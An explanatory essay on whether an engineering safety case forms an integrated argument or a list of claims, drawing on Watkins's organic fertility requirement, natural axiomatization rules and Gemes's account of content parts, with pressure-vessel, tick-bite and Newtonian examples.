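# Is a safety case an integrated theory or a list of separate claims?

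## What is a safety case, and what would make it more than a list?

A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Typically the organisation that runs the system (such as a nuclear plant or an oil platform) writes the case, and a regulator or another outside reader decides whether to accept it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a UK Ministry of Defence definition that requires a case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses the term more broadly in its guide for inspectors, *Safety cases* (2026), to cover all the documents an operator puts forward, from a summary report down to test results and training records. Real cases are therefore large, but their arguments have only a few kinds of part.

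### The parts of the argument

The top claim of a safety case is its conclusion, usually that the system is acceptably safe. Evidence rarely bears directly on such a vague claim, so the writer breaks it into supporting claims, and those into further ones, until each of the lowest claims is specific enough for evidence to support or refute it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes this procedure. One of ONR's examples of a claim is that nuclear fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to the release of fission products in normal operation and in the faults the designers anticipate. Evidence for this claim might include engineering calculations, experiments and operating experience.

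A warrant is the statement that justifies the step from supporting claims to the claim above them. The term appears in the work of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose studies of informal logic in the 1950s shaped early research on safety cases, according to Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) in *Safety Cases*. Readers tend to supply warrants without noticing. The computer scientist John Rushby (2015) gives an example from aviation in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* ("assurance case" is the wider term, which also covers properties such as security). Suppose an engineer shows that some part of an aircraft is safe in the air, on the ground and in the transition between the two. It follows that the part is always safe only if the aircraft has no other mode of operation, so the safety case has to state that as the warrant.

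A claim stated without support is an assumption. Some assumptions are critical to an argument. For example, the argument that a system is safe because its designers have eliminated every hazard depends on the claim that they have identified every hazard, which is a completeness claim.

### Two ways to draw it

Engineers often draw the argument as well as writing it out. They most often use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). In the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), rectangles called goals contain claims, and circles called solutions contain references to evidence. A parallelogram, called a strategy, can describe how a group of lower goals supports the goal above. Other symbols hold context, assumptions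 and justifications. Solid arrows run from each claim to whatever supports it, and no chain of arrows may lead back to its own start, so a claim cannot support itself. An author who draws two goals beneath a third asserts that if both are true, the third is true. The two arrows provide support as an "indivisible combination", in SCSC's phrase, rather than individually.

Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE), developed by the consultancy Adelard, has fewer symbols than GSN. A claim is a statement that a reader can assess as true or false; Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* gives the example "Unit testing is complete". An argument node explains how lower claims or evidence bear on the claim above, and the arrows point upwards, the opposite of GSN. CAE also has standard steps called blocks, such as splitting a claim about a system into claims about its components. Each block has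 a place for a side claim, which serves as a warrant. Rushby describes CAE as putting more emphasis on justifying each step, and GSN as putting more on the structure of the whole argument.

Neither notation requires the author to explain the step from the supporting claims to the claim above them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* often omits the side claims for brevity, but cautions that a real application would need them. NASA's *Claim-Argument-Evidence Notation Arguments* repeats Adelard's advice that the argument node is optional, though often good practice. An author may also leave out the strategy in GSN. A diagram can therefore be correct in either notation and show three claims beneath a fourth without explaining how they support it.

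### Where safety cases came from

Before safety cases, lawmakers mostly wrote lists of requirements. One example in Rushby's history is the American Steamboat Act of 1852, which required steamboat owners to have their boilers tested with water under pressure and to fit a safety valve. Britain passed comparable laws. Between the decade from 1866 and the decade from 1886, boiler explosions there fell from 561 to 317 and deaths from 636 to 185, even though manufacturers had come to run their boilers at much higher pressures. An 1899 assessment attributed the improvement to better design, operation and technology. It is hard to say how much the laws themselves contributed, but the record gives no reason to dismiss well-made lists of requirements.

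The British nuclear industry began to write safety cases for its designs in the 1950s, after the Windscale accident of 1957, and legislation made them compulsory in 1965. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens gave the idea a wider rationale. It argued that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulators should set goals and let them choose the methods. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people, and Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases for the offshore oil industry. Reportable offshore accidents in the UK fell by more than 75 per cent within a decade, but the fall may have had other causes, and Habli and colleagues found very little research on whether safety cases improve safety. The practice has spread to rail, defence, medicine and other fields, and AI developers including Anthropic and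 Google DeepMind have begun to adopt it.

The early nuclear safety cases were prose narratives about a design. In the late 1970s, British engineers were considering an American type of reactor that relied on computers for more of its functions, including emergency shutdown. They realised they had no good way to fit computers into the safety case, so they required an explicit argument for why the evidence met the safety goals. Even then, the argument could be hard to find. Rushby quotes three researchers who reported in 1995 that, with the industrial cases they studied, they always had to annotate and cross-reference the text to find the argument themselves, though it was often convincing once they had.

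### Axioms, consequences and tests

In logic, an axiom is a statement that serves as a starting point for a theory and is not derived from the theory's other statements. A consequence of a set of axioms is any statement that must be true if all of them are true. Suppose that every valve of a certain make closes within two seconds of a signal, and that valve 7 is of that make. Together, these statements imply that valve 7 closes within two seconds of a signal, but neither implies it alone.

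A testable consequence of a set of claims is a statement that follows from them and that an observation could show to be false. The statement about valve 7 is testable because timing the valve could show that it takes three seconds to close. The claims also imply that valve 7 will eventually close after a signal, but no observation could refute that, because a valve still open after an hour might close in the next minute.

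The supporting claims of a safety case loosely resemble axioms, and the top claim a consequence. The engineers who developed structured safety cases knew they could not prove a system safe, so they settled for an inductive argument, in which the supporting claims give strong grounds for the conclusion without guaranteeing it. Rushby proposes a stricter standard, in which the lower claims at each step of the argument together entail the claim above them. The only doubt left would then be about whether the evidence supports the lowest claims. He favors this standard because it tells reviewers exactly what to check at each step, whereas there is no agreed criterion for when an inductive step is good enough. He calls the proposal radical and leaves open whether engineers can follow it in practice.

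### One pressure vessel, two safety cases

Take a steel vessel that holds gas. Above a certain pressure, the limit, it may burst. A sensor monitors the pressure, and a valve on the supply line can cut off the flow of gas into the vessel. "Excess pressure" here means pressure above a set point, which the designers have placed somewhat below the limit. Two engineers each write a safety case with the same top claim, that the vessel is acceptably safe. The first engineer offers these supporting claims:

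1. Excess pressure triggers a signal.
2. The signal closes the valve within two seconds.
3. Closing the valve in that time keeps the pressure below the limit.

The second engineer offers these:

1. The staff are certified.
2. The steel meets its standard.
3. The software was reviewed.

Each claim in the first version can be tested separately. A technician can raise the pressure past the set point and check for the signal, or send the signal by hand and time the valve. But the three claims also form a chain, which implies that if the pressure passes the set point, it will still stay below the limit. No claim yields that prediction alone, because the first covers only the signal, the second covers only the valve, and the third does not establish whether the valve will close in time.

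Even this chain doesn't rule out a delay before the signal. The two seconds in the second claim start at the signal, but the gas has been building up since the pressure passed the set point. If the sensor takes ten seconds to respond, all three claims could be true and the vessel could still burst. The chain needs a warrant that the signal comes at once, which can be supplied by reading "triggers" as "triggers at once". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) contains a similar argument, which draws on tests of an emergency protocol for taking down a dangerous AI system. Three supporting claims in that argument imply the claim above them only with a warrant that the activities they describe follow one another without delay.

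An inspector can check all three claims in the second version by asking for the certificates, having a sample of the steel tested and reading the record of the software review, and any of the claims might turn out to be false. They are all relevant to safety, since weak steel bursts sooner and bad software may miss an alarm. But it is hard to name anything that a reader could predict from the three together and not from one of them alone. None of them mentions pressure. A reader who is reassured by them is relying on knowledge of how vessels fail that is not in the case.

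The two versions look alike when drawn in GSN. Each is one rectangle above three others, and each of those three has a circle of evidence beneath it. *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, part of the Ministry of Defence's ASEMS safety guidance, warns that such diagrams can give "an unrealistic impression of rigour" when people apply the technique badly, and that readers will find it harder to spot what is missing from an argument than to review what is there. ONR lists a related symptom of a poor safety case, in which all the expected elements seem to be present but no clear "route map" shows how they fit together.

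When a claim turns out to be false, the difference between the two versions matters to the person who must accept or reject the case. Suppose an inspector finds a maintenance record in which the valve took three seconds to close. In the first version, the third claim covers only closures within two seconds, so the case no longer gives any reason to expect the pressure to stay below the limit. The engineer must either fix the valve or show that three seconds is soon enough. Now suppose that, in the second version, the software review skipped a module. The inspector can't tell from the case whether pressure control depends on that module, so the person deciding must either accept the case on a guess or reject it over an omission that may be harmless.

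Unlinked claims can still be useful. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, sets out 71 objectives for the most critical software but no explicit argument for why meeting them makes an aircraft safe. Yet Rushby wrote in 2015 that nobody had traced a serious aircraft incident to faulty software, though investigators had traced some to faulty requirements, which fall outside the guidelines. One explanation he considers is that the committee that chose the objectives presumably had reasons for thinking they were sufficient together, but did not record them. If so, a list may work well for a familiar kind of system because somebody worked out long ago how the items connect. A reader of the second vessel case cannot tell whether anybody has done this for its claims.

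So the two versions differ in an important way that neither the number of claims nor the shape of the diagram captures. A requirement from the philosophy of science might capture it. John Watkins held that a set of statements is a theory only if its axioms together yield testable consequences that the parts do not yield separately. He had scientific theories in mind, whereas a safety case is an argument about one particular system, and its evidence often includes certificates and review records. Can his requirement distinguish an integrated safety case from a list of assurance claims, and what should count as testable in such arguments?

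## What does Watkins's requirement say?

Watkins (1984) called his requirement organic fertility in *Science and Scepticism*. As Gemes (2006) summarizes it in *Content & Watkins's account of natural axiomatizations*, a theory is organically fertile if it has more testable consequences as a whole than its axioms have between them.

Gemes's main text treats organic fertility as desirable in a theory, but in a note he quotes a stronger phrase from Watkins, "a condition for theoryhood". Only the stronger version could separate a theory from a list, because under the weaker one a set of claims without organic fertility is still a theory, though a poor one.

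### The trouble with "and"

Watkins rejected logicians' common habit of calling any set of sentences a theory. For example, joining "all ravens are black" and "salt dissolves in water" with "and" produces a single statement that observation could refute. This statement has more content than either half, but nobody would call it a theory.

This problem was especially awkward for Watkins. Oddie (1989), in *The unity of theories*, describes him as a critical rationalist, which places him in the school of the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper held that a statement is scientific only if observation could refute it, and he proposed that a theory's simplicity is the same thing as its falsifiability. Maxwell, in *Non-Empirical Requirements Scientific Theories Must Satisfy*, objects that adding an independently testable hypothesis always makes a theory more falsifiable but usually makes it much less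 simple. For example, Newton's theory of gravitation plus a well-tested claim about salt has more testable content than Newton's theory alone and is just as successful. Anyone who judged theories only by testable content and success would have to prefer the version with the salt. Maxwell points out that physicists never even consider such rivals, so they must be relying on some further standard.

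Requiring a theory to be a single statement doesn't ensure that it is integrated, because unrelated laws can be combined into one formula. Maxwell retells a joke by the physicist Richard Feynman about a universe with ten billion unrelated laws. One of the laws might be F = ma, which is true exactly when (F − ma)² = 0. If we rewrite every law this way and call the sum of the squares A, then A = 0 is true exactly when all ten billion laws are, because a sum of squares is zero only if each square is zero. The formula is very short, but the laws are still unrelated. Watkins looked instead at what follows from the claims when someone uses them together.

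### Testable content

Comparing a theory with its parts requires a unit of testable content. Watkins uses the singular predictive implication, which is roughly a statement that if this is observed here, that will be observed there. For example, "All ravens are black" implies that if the bird on the fence is a raven, it is black. The prediction is conditional because the general statement doesn't imply that there is a raven on the fence or anywhere else. It concerns a particular bird because particular cases refute general statements, as a single white raven would refute this one. *John Watkins on the empirical basis and the corroboration of scientific theories* describes Popper's view that a scientific hypothesis covers infinitely many states of affairs, while the statements that could falsify it are singular.

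A general statement has infinitely many singular predictions, so theories can't be compared by counting their predictions. Watkins's comparative measures rank theories without giving each one a number. The simplest ranking is by inclusion. "All birds are black" has more testable content than "all ravens are black" because it yields every prediction about ravens and further predictions about sparrows. Inclusion can't rank the raven statement against one about salt, because each yields predictions that the other lacks. This limit doesn't matter for organic fertility, which only involves comparing a theory with its own parts. Whatever follows from one axiom also follows from all of them, so the whole has at least as much testable content as any part, and the remaining question is whether it has anything extra.

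### Two claims that are testable only together

The smallest example has two axioms:

- All P are T.
- All T are Q.

Gemes uses this pair to discuss how to divide a theory into its parts. Suppose also that observers can tell whether something is P and whether it is Q, but cannot tell whether it is T. For example, let P be the people bitten by a certain kind of tick, T the people who carry a microbe that no instrument can yet detect, and Q the people who get a rash within a month.

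The claim that everyone with a bite carries the microbe predicts nothing observable by itself, because it could be true whatever doctors record about bites and rashes. The claim that every carrier gets a rash can't be refuted by itself either, because there might be no carriers. But together the two claims imply that everyone with a bite gets a rash, so one person with a bite and no rash refutes the pair.

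The two axioms together imply nothing about bites and rashes beyond "All P are Q". If that generalisation is true, both axioms can always be true as well, for instance if the carriers of the microbe are exactly the people with bites. So neither axiom has testable content alone, and together they have as much as an ordinary observational generalisation.

A claim that nobody can test alone may therefore still contribute testable content to a theory. Kamps makes a similar point about the social sciences in *On the Process of Axiomatizing Scientific Theories*. He writes that researchers cannot test many of a theory's basic propositions directly, but can test them indirectly through what they imply. An indirect test may not identify which claim is false, however. The person with a bite and no rash shows only that at least one of the two axioms is false. To find out which, doctors would need some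 other connection to the microbe, such as a second symptom that all carriers have.

### Newton's laws

The same pattern appears in physics. Maxwell's version of Feynman's joke begins with two real laws as examples from a very long list of distinct laws. One is Newton's second law, F = ma, which relates the force on a body to its mass and acceleration. The other is Newton's law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/d², which gives the force between two bodies from their masses and the distance between them (G is a constant).

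These two laws are much more closely connected than ravens and salt. Suppose observers can measure masses, distances and motions, but not forces. The second law alone is then compatible with any motion, since one can always suppose that the force needed to produce it was acting. The law of gravitation alone specifies a force but not what the force does to a body. Together they yield m₁a = Gm₁m₂/d², and since m₁ cancels, a = Gm₂/d². So a heavy body and a light one at the same distance from the Earth should fall with the same acceleration, which should decrease with the square of the distance. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple in an orchard, so its acceleration towards the Earth should be about 1/3,600 of the apple's, or 0.0027 metres per second squared. The Moon's observed orbit gives nearly the same figure.

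The derivation has a hidden premise that no force other than gravity acts on the body. It needs this premise because the F in the second law is the total force, whereas the law of gravitation covers only gravity. The premise plays much the same role as a completeness claim in a safety case.

In reality, physicists can measure some forces, for example with a spring balance, so each law has tests of its own. The prediction about falling bodies still needs both laws. Whether a law can be tested by itself depends on the instruments available. The claim about the microbe would also become testable by itself if somebody invented a blood test for the microbe.

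### Keeping conjunctions out

The claims about ravens and salt together entail that all ravens are black *and* salt dissolves in water. A white raven would refute this statement, so it is testable, and neither claim entails it alone. If it counted as a joint consequence, any two unrelated testable claims would meet the requirement, which would then exclude almost nothing.

Watkins's unit is a prediction about particular things, so it excludes this conjunction. But a longer statement has the right form and needs both claims: "if this bird is a raven and that lump in the water is salt, then the bird is black and the lump will dissolve". Allowing each prediction only one outcome would exclude this statement too, because it would split into two predictions, each of which follows from one of the claims. By contrast, "if a tick has bitten this person, she will get a rash" has a single outcome and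 still needs both axioms about the microbe.

Another way to exclude conjunctions, with quite different results, is to pool all the testable consequences of the separate axioms and count as extra only what does not follow from the pool. The statement about ravens and salt is no longer extra, because both halves are in the pool. The prediction about bites and rashes is still extra, because there the pool is empty. If the axioms are "all P are Q" and "all Q are R", and observers can check all three properties, the axioms together imply that all P are R. Neither implies this alone, and the prediction has one outcome, but it is not extra, because both axioms are testable and so are in the pool. Under pooling, a theory can be organically fertile only if some of its axioms go beyond what can be tested separately. Gemes compares the whole with the "sum" of the parts' testable consequences, which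 fits either method.

Gemes mentions Kepler's three laws of planetary motion because the philosopher Michael Friedman had observed that joining them into one statement does not reduce them to something simpler. Together, however, they yield new predictions. Suppose an astronomer knows several points on a planet's path but has only one dated sighting of the planet. She can draw the whole orbit because planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus. She can then work out how long the planet takes to go round, using the Earth's year as a scale, because the period of an orbit depends on its size. Finally, she can work out where the planet will be next March because a line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Kepler's laws pass Watkins's requirement if each prediction may have only one outcome, but they fail if she pools their testable consequences, because astronomers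 can test each law separately.

Pooling has some merit in physics, where Kepler's laws are regularities in what astronomers see and it took Newton's theory to explain them. For safety cases, pooling would be perverse, because engineers try to make each claim checkable, and the better they succeeded, the less their argument would count as integrated. A technician can separately test the signal, the valve and the effect of closing the valve on the pressure vessel. Under pooling, the chain of claims about them would therefore yield nothing extra, even though that chain distinguished the safety case from a list. Requiring a single outcome keeps unrelated claims out without this side effect, so it is the better rule for safety cases.

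### A strong and a weak reading

Two axioms can be divided into two groups in only one way. Three or more can be divided in several ways, so "the whole yields more than its parts" has two readings. On the weak reading, at least some of the axioms must have a joint consequence. On the strong reading, however the axioms are divided into two groups, the whole set must yield a testable consequence that neither group yields.

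Suppose someone adds "all ravens are black" to the two axioms about the microbe. The set of three passes on the weak reading, because it still predicts that people with bites will get rashes. It fails on the strong reading, because it can be split into the raven axiom and the two microbe axioms, and every prediction of a single outcome that follows from the whole set already follows from one of those groups.

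Taken literally, Gemes's summary supports the weak reading, since he compares the whole theory with each of its parts. But Watkins's purpose requires the strong reading. He wanted to show that not just any set of sentences is a theory, and on the weak reading anyone could add any number of unrelated claims to a good theory and still have a theory. Maxwell's unwanted rivals to accepted physics consist partly of such additions.

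The strong reading looks laborious to apply. There are seven ways to divide four axioms into two groups, and 511 ways to divide ten. Often, though, there is a shortcut. Kamps translated into formal logic a theory that the sociologist Hans Zetterberg published in 1965. It has four axioms about social groups:

- The more associates each member has, the greater the division of labour.
- The greater the division of labour, the greater the solidarity.
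- The greater the solidarity, the greater the consensus.
- The greater the solidarity, the fewer people the group rejects for each member who breaks its norms.

If researchers can measure all five quantities, the axiom that links division of labour to solidarity has a joint consequence with each of the other three. With the axiom about associates, it implies that groups whose members have more associates have more solidarity. With the axiom about consensus, it implies that groups with more division of labour have more consensus, and with the axiom about rejection, that they reject fewer people. Every way of splitting the four axioms into two sets separates this axiom from at least one of the others, and so loses a prediction. Zetterberg's theory therefore meets the requirement on the strong reading, and there is no need to check all seven splits individually.

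### Is the requirement too easy to pass?

Observational generalisations can meet Watkins's requirement just by sharing a term. "All ravens are black" and "black things warm up quickly in the sun" together predict that ravens warm up quickly in the sun. Few people would call that pair a theory, and it would be easy to write dozens more like it.

Two claims can share a term and still have no joint consequence, as with "All ravens are black" and "all coal is black." The shared term has to come at the end of one claim and the beginning of the other, so that a reader can pass from one to the other. This is easy to get wrong. Zetterberg believed he could derive six further propositions from his axioms, but Kamps could derive only four. One that failed was that groups with more consensus reject fewer people, which Zetterberg inferred from the axioms linking solidarity to consensus and solidarity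 to rejection. Both axioms begin with solidarity, so they don't connect in the way he needed. Using a program that searches for counterexamples, Kamps found one in which two groups differ only in their consensus. Since they have the same solidarity, both axioms hold, yet the group with more consensus rejects just as many people as the other. So even an easy version of the requirement can reveal that claims with a shared term aren't logically connected, if someone actually carries out the derivations.

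Maxwell imagines a more troubling case, a theory that agrees with Newton's except for solid gold spheres of between one and two thousand tons. When two of these are alone in space and up to a mile apart, they attract each other according to the inverse cube of the distance instead of the inverse square. The theory can be stated as three axioms: the second law, the usual law of gravitation for everything else, and the special law for gold spheres. If forces are unobservable, neither law of attraction predicts any motion without the second law. The theory therefore passes even on the strong reading, because any division of the axioms into two groups separates the second law from at least one of the laws of attraction. Yet it is the sort of patchwork that physicists reject. Maxwell considers a theory unified when the same laws govern all the phenomena it covers. He argues that Watkins and others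 went wrong by looking for unity in a theory's axioms instead of in what it asserts about the world.

The gold spheres example shows that organic fertility is not enough for unity. It doesn't refute Watkins's claim that organic fertility is a necessary condition for being a theory, because a set of claims can meet one condition and fail others. A weak requirement can also be useful for telling an argument from a list, as long as lists fail it. The ravens and salt example fails it, but only if the two original statements are taken as the axioms. An author who chose other axioms with the same overall content might make the example pass. Watkins therefore needed rules for a natural axiomatization, which divides a theory into axioms in a way that reflects its real parts.

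## Can any list be rewritten so that it passes?

The claims about ravens and salt fail Watkins's requirement because neither of them helps the other to predict anything. Suppose, though, that their author keeps the first claim and rewords the second:

1. All ravens are black.
2. If all ravens are black, then salt dissolves in water.

This pair is logically equivalent to the original one, so it has the same consequences. But the prediction that a particular lump of salt will dissolve now needs both statements, because the first is only about ravens and the second implies nothing about salt without the first. The prediction is about a single outcome, so the rule against conjunctions does not exclude it.

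The trick also works on longer lists. The author keeps one claim, N, and makes every other claim conditional on it, so that B becomes "if N then B" and C becomes "if N then C". Any division of the statements into two groups then separates N from at least one of the conditionals, so a prediction is lost. A list of unrelated testable claims therefore passes even on the strong reading. N doesn't need to be testable, or even to make sense.

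### The nothing and the harbour bridge

The same trick had already caused trouble for the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who wanted a criterion of empirical significance, a way to tell factual statements from metaphysical ones. Gemes (1998), in *Hypothetico-Deductivism*, quotes Ayer's 1936 proposal, which is roughly that a statement is factual if, together with some other premises, it implies something about experience that those premises don't imply on their own.

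Ayer and his allies particularly disliked Martin Heidegger's sentence "The nothing nothings". Gemes puts it into a theory with two axioms:

1. The nothing nothings.
2. If the nothing nothings, then Sydney has a harbour bridge.

Together these imply that Sydney has a harbour bridge, which anyone there can check. The second axiom alone doesn't imply this, so Heidegger's sentence counts as factual by Ayer's criterion.

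The obvious reply is that the theory really consists of "the nothing nothings" and "Sydney has a harbour bridge", and that deleting the first loses no observable consequences. Gemes builds this reply into a repaired criterion, which tests whether a statement contributes to a theory's observable consequences only after someone has divided the theory into its natural axioms. Ayer was judging single sentences and Watkins whole theories, but both needed to say what the parts of a theory are before they could say what a statement contributes to it.

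### Watkins's five rules

Watkins proposed five rules for a natural axiomatization, which Gemes sets out:

1. **Independence.** Each axiom must be logically independent of the others taken together. This blocks padding, such as adding "everyone with a bite gets a rash" to the two axioms about the microbe, which already imply it.
2. **Non-redundancy.** No term may appear where it makes no difference. This blocks axioms like "everything is F, and everything is either G or not G", in which G is idle. Gemes adds that the rule should apply to each axiom separately, because a term that is idle in one axiom may be essential in another.
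3. **Segregation.** Where an author can state axioms in purely theoretical terms without breaking the other rules, she should. This blocks axioms that needlessly mix claims about unobservable things with claims about what people can see.
4. **Wajsberg's requirement.** No axiom may contain a smaller component that is a theorem, meaning a consequence of the whole set, or that becomes one when the axiom's own "all" or "some" is put in front of it. This blocks "if N then B" in a theory that implies N.
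5. **Decomposition.** If an equivalent but larger (though still finite) set of axioms also obeys the first four rules, the author should use the larger set. This blocks an author from joining separate laws with "and" and presenting them as one.

The fourth rule, named after the logician Mordchaj Wajsberg, defeats the trick. It rules out "If all ravens are black, then salt dissolves in water" because that sentence contains "all ravens are black", which is itself a theorem. The author then has to go back to the original two claims, which fail.

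Gemes complains that this rule is ad hoc. Each of the others matches some intuition about what a natural set of axioms looks like, while the only support for Wajsberg's requirement is that it removes counterexamples. That would be tolerable if it removed them all, but it doesn't. Suppose a list claims that there are no unicorns and that there are no dragons. An author can replace it with the equivalent pair "all unicorns are dragons" and "there are no dragons". Neither claim alone implies that there are no unicorns, but together they do, so the list now has a joint consequence. Gemes gives this example in symbols and notes that the fourth rule permits it. The components of "all unicorns are dragons" are "is a unicorn" and "is a dragon", and the theory doesn't imply that everything is a unicorn or that everything is a dragon.

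### Oddie's four axioms

The unicorns show that the rules let in a bad set of axioms. Oddie found a case in which they also throw out a good one. Gemes states it for the pair "all P are T" and "all T are Q", which in the tick example are the claims that everyone with a bite carries the microbe and that every carrier gets a rash. Oddie's replacement has four axioms:

1. Everyone with a bite and a rash carries the microbe.
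2. Nobody with a bite and no rash carries the microbe.
3. Nobody with neither a bite nor a rash carries the microbe.
4. Everyone with a bite and no rash carries the microbe.

The second and fourth contradict each other only about people who have a bite and no rash, so together they imply that there are no such people.

There are eight possible combinations of bite, microbe and rash, and a truth table shows which of them each axiom excludes.

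| Bite (P) | Microbe (T) | Rash (Q) | Excluded in the original pair by | Excluded in Oddie's set by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | – | – |
| yes | yes | no | all T are Q | axiom 2 |
| yes | no | yes | all P are T | axiom 1 |
| yes | no | no | all P are T | axiom 4 |
| no | yes | yes | – | – |
| no | yes | no | all T are Q | axiom 3 |
| no | no | yes | – | – |
| no | no | no | – | – |

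Both sets exclude the same four rows, so they are logically equivalent. The original axioms exclude two rows each, while Oddie's exclude one each. Since no two of Oddie's axioms exclude the same row, each is independent of the other three. For example, if the world contains only one person, who has a bite and a rash but no microbe, Oddie's first axiom is false and the other three are true. There is a similar world for each of the other axioms.

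The four axioms also satisfy the other rules. No term is idle, and none of their components is a theorem. They satisfy the segregation rule because Gemes stipulates that all three terms are theoretical. That rule makes no difference in the tick example either, because the theory implies nothing about the microbe alone. The decomposition rule therefore disqualifies the original pair of axioms, because an equivalent set of four satisfies the first four rules.

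This matters because the original set meets the requirement and Oddie's version doesn't. In the original, the prediction that everyone with a bite gets a rash needs both axioms. In Oddie's version, it follows from the second and fourth axioms, and the first and third add nothing testable. The axioms can therefore be split into those two pairs without losing any prediction, so this version fails on the strong reading. The rules were meant to stop lists from passing as theories, but they also reject this theory when it is written in Oddie's form.

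### Zahar's repair

In 1991 the philosopher Elie Zahar proposed a stricter version of Wajsberg's requirement. His own rule is very complicated, but *Content & Watkins' Account of Natural Axiomatizations*, an earlier draft of Gemes's paper, gives a near equivalent. That version forbids any axiom that can be reworded, without new terms, to contain a theorem as a component. For example, Oddie's first axiom is equivalent to "if someone has a rash, then if she has a bite, she carries the microbe". The last part is true of everyone if the theory is true, so the rule forbids the axiom. In a theory that implies that nothing is a dragon, the rule also forbids "all unicorns are dragons", because that is equivalent to "whatever is not a dragon is not a unicorn".

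Gemes accepts that Zahar's revision deals with these counterexamples, but he objects that it splits laws containing "if and only if". For example, a medical theory might include the law that people have a certain disease if and only if they have virus B. Wherever the revised rule permits this law, it also permits two separate axioms, that everyone with the disease has the virus and that everyone with the virus has the disease. The decomposition rule then requires the two axioms instead of the single law. By the same reasoning, F = ma would have to be split into "F is at least ma" and "F is at most ma". Gemes concedes in a footnote that Wajsberg's original rule has the same defect.

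Gemes thinks the split leads to absurd conclusions about evidence. Suppose everybody has the disease and nobody has the virus. The theory could hardly be more wrong. Yet "everyone with the virus has the disease" would be true, because nobody has the virus. Researchers would then have to say they had conclusively confirmed one of the theory's axioms.

Some readers may not share this intuition, since a doctor could reasonably regard "the virus is enough to cause the disease" and "nothing else causes it" as separate claims, supported by separate studies. But the split also causes trouble for organic fertility, which is what Watkins wanted the rules for. If doctors can observe both the virus and the disease, the two halves of the law have no joint consequence with a single outcome, so a theory consisting of that one law would become a list of two items and fail the requirement. Newton's theory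 still meets the requirement when F = ma is split in the same way, because the law of gravitation gives an upper limit on a body's acceleration with one half and a lower limit with the other.

### Content parts

Gemes replaces Wajsberg's requirement with the rule that every axiom must be a content part of the theory. The rule rests on the idea that some consequences of a theory are only diluted versions of what it claims. For example, "There are no black ravens" implies "there are no black ravens or Sydney has a harbour bridge". The second statement is true because Sydney has a harbour bridge. If it counted as part of the first, the first would be partly true, and so would every other false statement.

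Conditionals cause the same problem. Someone could axiomatize the tick theory as "everyone with a bite carries the microbe" and "if everyone with a bite carries the microbe, then every carrier gets a rash". If a doctor finds a patient with a bite and no microbe, that patient refutes the first axiom but also makes the second one true, because its "if" clause is false. So if the second axiom were a real part of the theory, the doctor would have proved part of the theory by finding a counterexample to it, a result Gemes calls "simply monstrous".

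His definition starts from atomic sentences, which are the simplest sentences of a language and contain no "and", "or", "not", "if" or "all". "Ann has a bite" is an example. An atomic sentence is relevant to a statement α if, in at least one situation where α is true, changing the truth value of that sentence alone would make α false. A relevant model of α assigns "true" or "false" to every atomic sentence relevant to α, and to no others, in a way that makes α true. Then α is a content part of β if and only if:

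1. α and β are both contingent, meaning that logic alone does not settle whether they are true;
2. β implies α;
3. every relevant model of α can be extended to a relevant model of β, by adding truth values for further atomic sentences and changing none of those already assigned.

If R(α) stands for the set of relevant models of α, and ⊢ for "implies", the definition for contingent α and β is:

α is a content part of β ⇔ β ⊢ α, and for every m in R(α) there is an n in R(β) such that m ⊆ n.

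For this purpose, a statement about everyone works like a long conjunction about Ann, Bob and each other named person. *A New Theory of Content II* (Gemes 1997) gives a simpler equivalent definition of a content part for languages without "all" and "some". A content part is the strongest consequence of the theory that can be stated with the atomic sentences relevant to that part. A diluted consequence is not a content part, because a stronger one can be stated in the same terms.

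In the easiest case, the theory is that the nothing nothings and that Sydney has a harbour bridge. The conditional "if the nothing nothings, then Sydney has a harbour bridge" has two relevant atomic sentences and three relevant models: both sentences are true, both are false, or only the one about the bridge is true. Only the first model extends to a model of the theory, which needs both sentences to be true, so the conditional is not a content part. "Sydney has a harbour bridge" is a content part, because it has a single relevant model, in which it is true, and adding that the nothing nothings turns this into a model of the theory. "All unicorns are dragons" fails in the same way as the conditional, because it allows a thing to be both a unicorn and a dragon, while under the theory there are neither.

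In the tick example, take Ann and the original axiom "all P are T". What it implies about her is that if she has a bite, she carries the microbe. This has three relevant models:

- Ann has a bite and the microbe. Adding a rash gives a combination that the theory allows.
- Ann has the microbe but no bite. Adding a rash works here too.
- Ann has neither. She may have a rash or not.

Every model can be extended, and the same is true for everyone else, so the axiom is a content part. A similar check shows that "all T are Q" is also a content part.

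Oddie's first axiom implies that if Ann has a bite and a rash, she carries the microbe. All three atomic sentences about her are relevant, and the axiom allows seven of their eight combinations. One of the seven is a bite with no microbe and no rash. The theory excludes this combination, and there is no fourth fact about Ann that could change this, so the axiom isn't a content part. Oddie's other three axioms fail for the same reason, because each excludes only one combination while the theory excludes four. There is then no larger set to select under the decomposition rule, so the original pair is restored.

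The new rule also doesn't split "if and only if" laws into parts. For example, "everyone with the virus has the disease" is not a content part of "people have the disease if and only if they have the virus", because it allows someone to have the disease without the virus, which the full law rules out.

The content requirement depends only on which situations an axiom allows, while Wajsberg's requirement depends on how an author writes the axiom. Gemes proves in the 1997 paper that logically equivalent statements have the same content parts, so an author can't get round the content requirement by rewording an axiom. The check is mechanical for languages without "all" and "some", and for general statements that mention only properties of single things. There is no general procedure for statements about relations between things, but there is none for ordinary logical consequence between such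 statements either.

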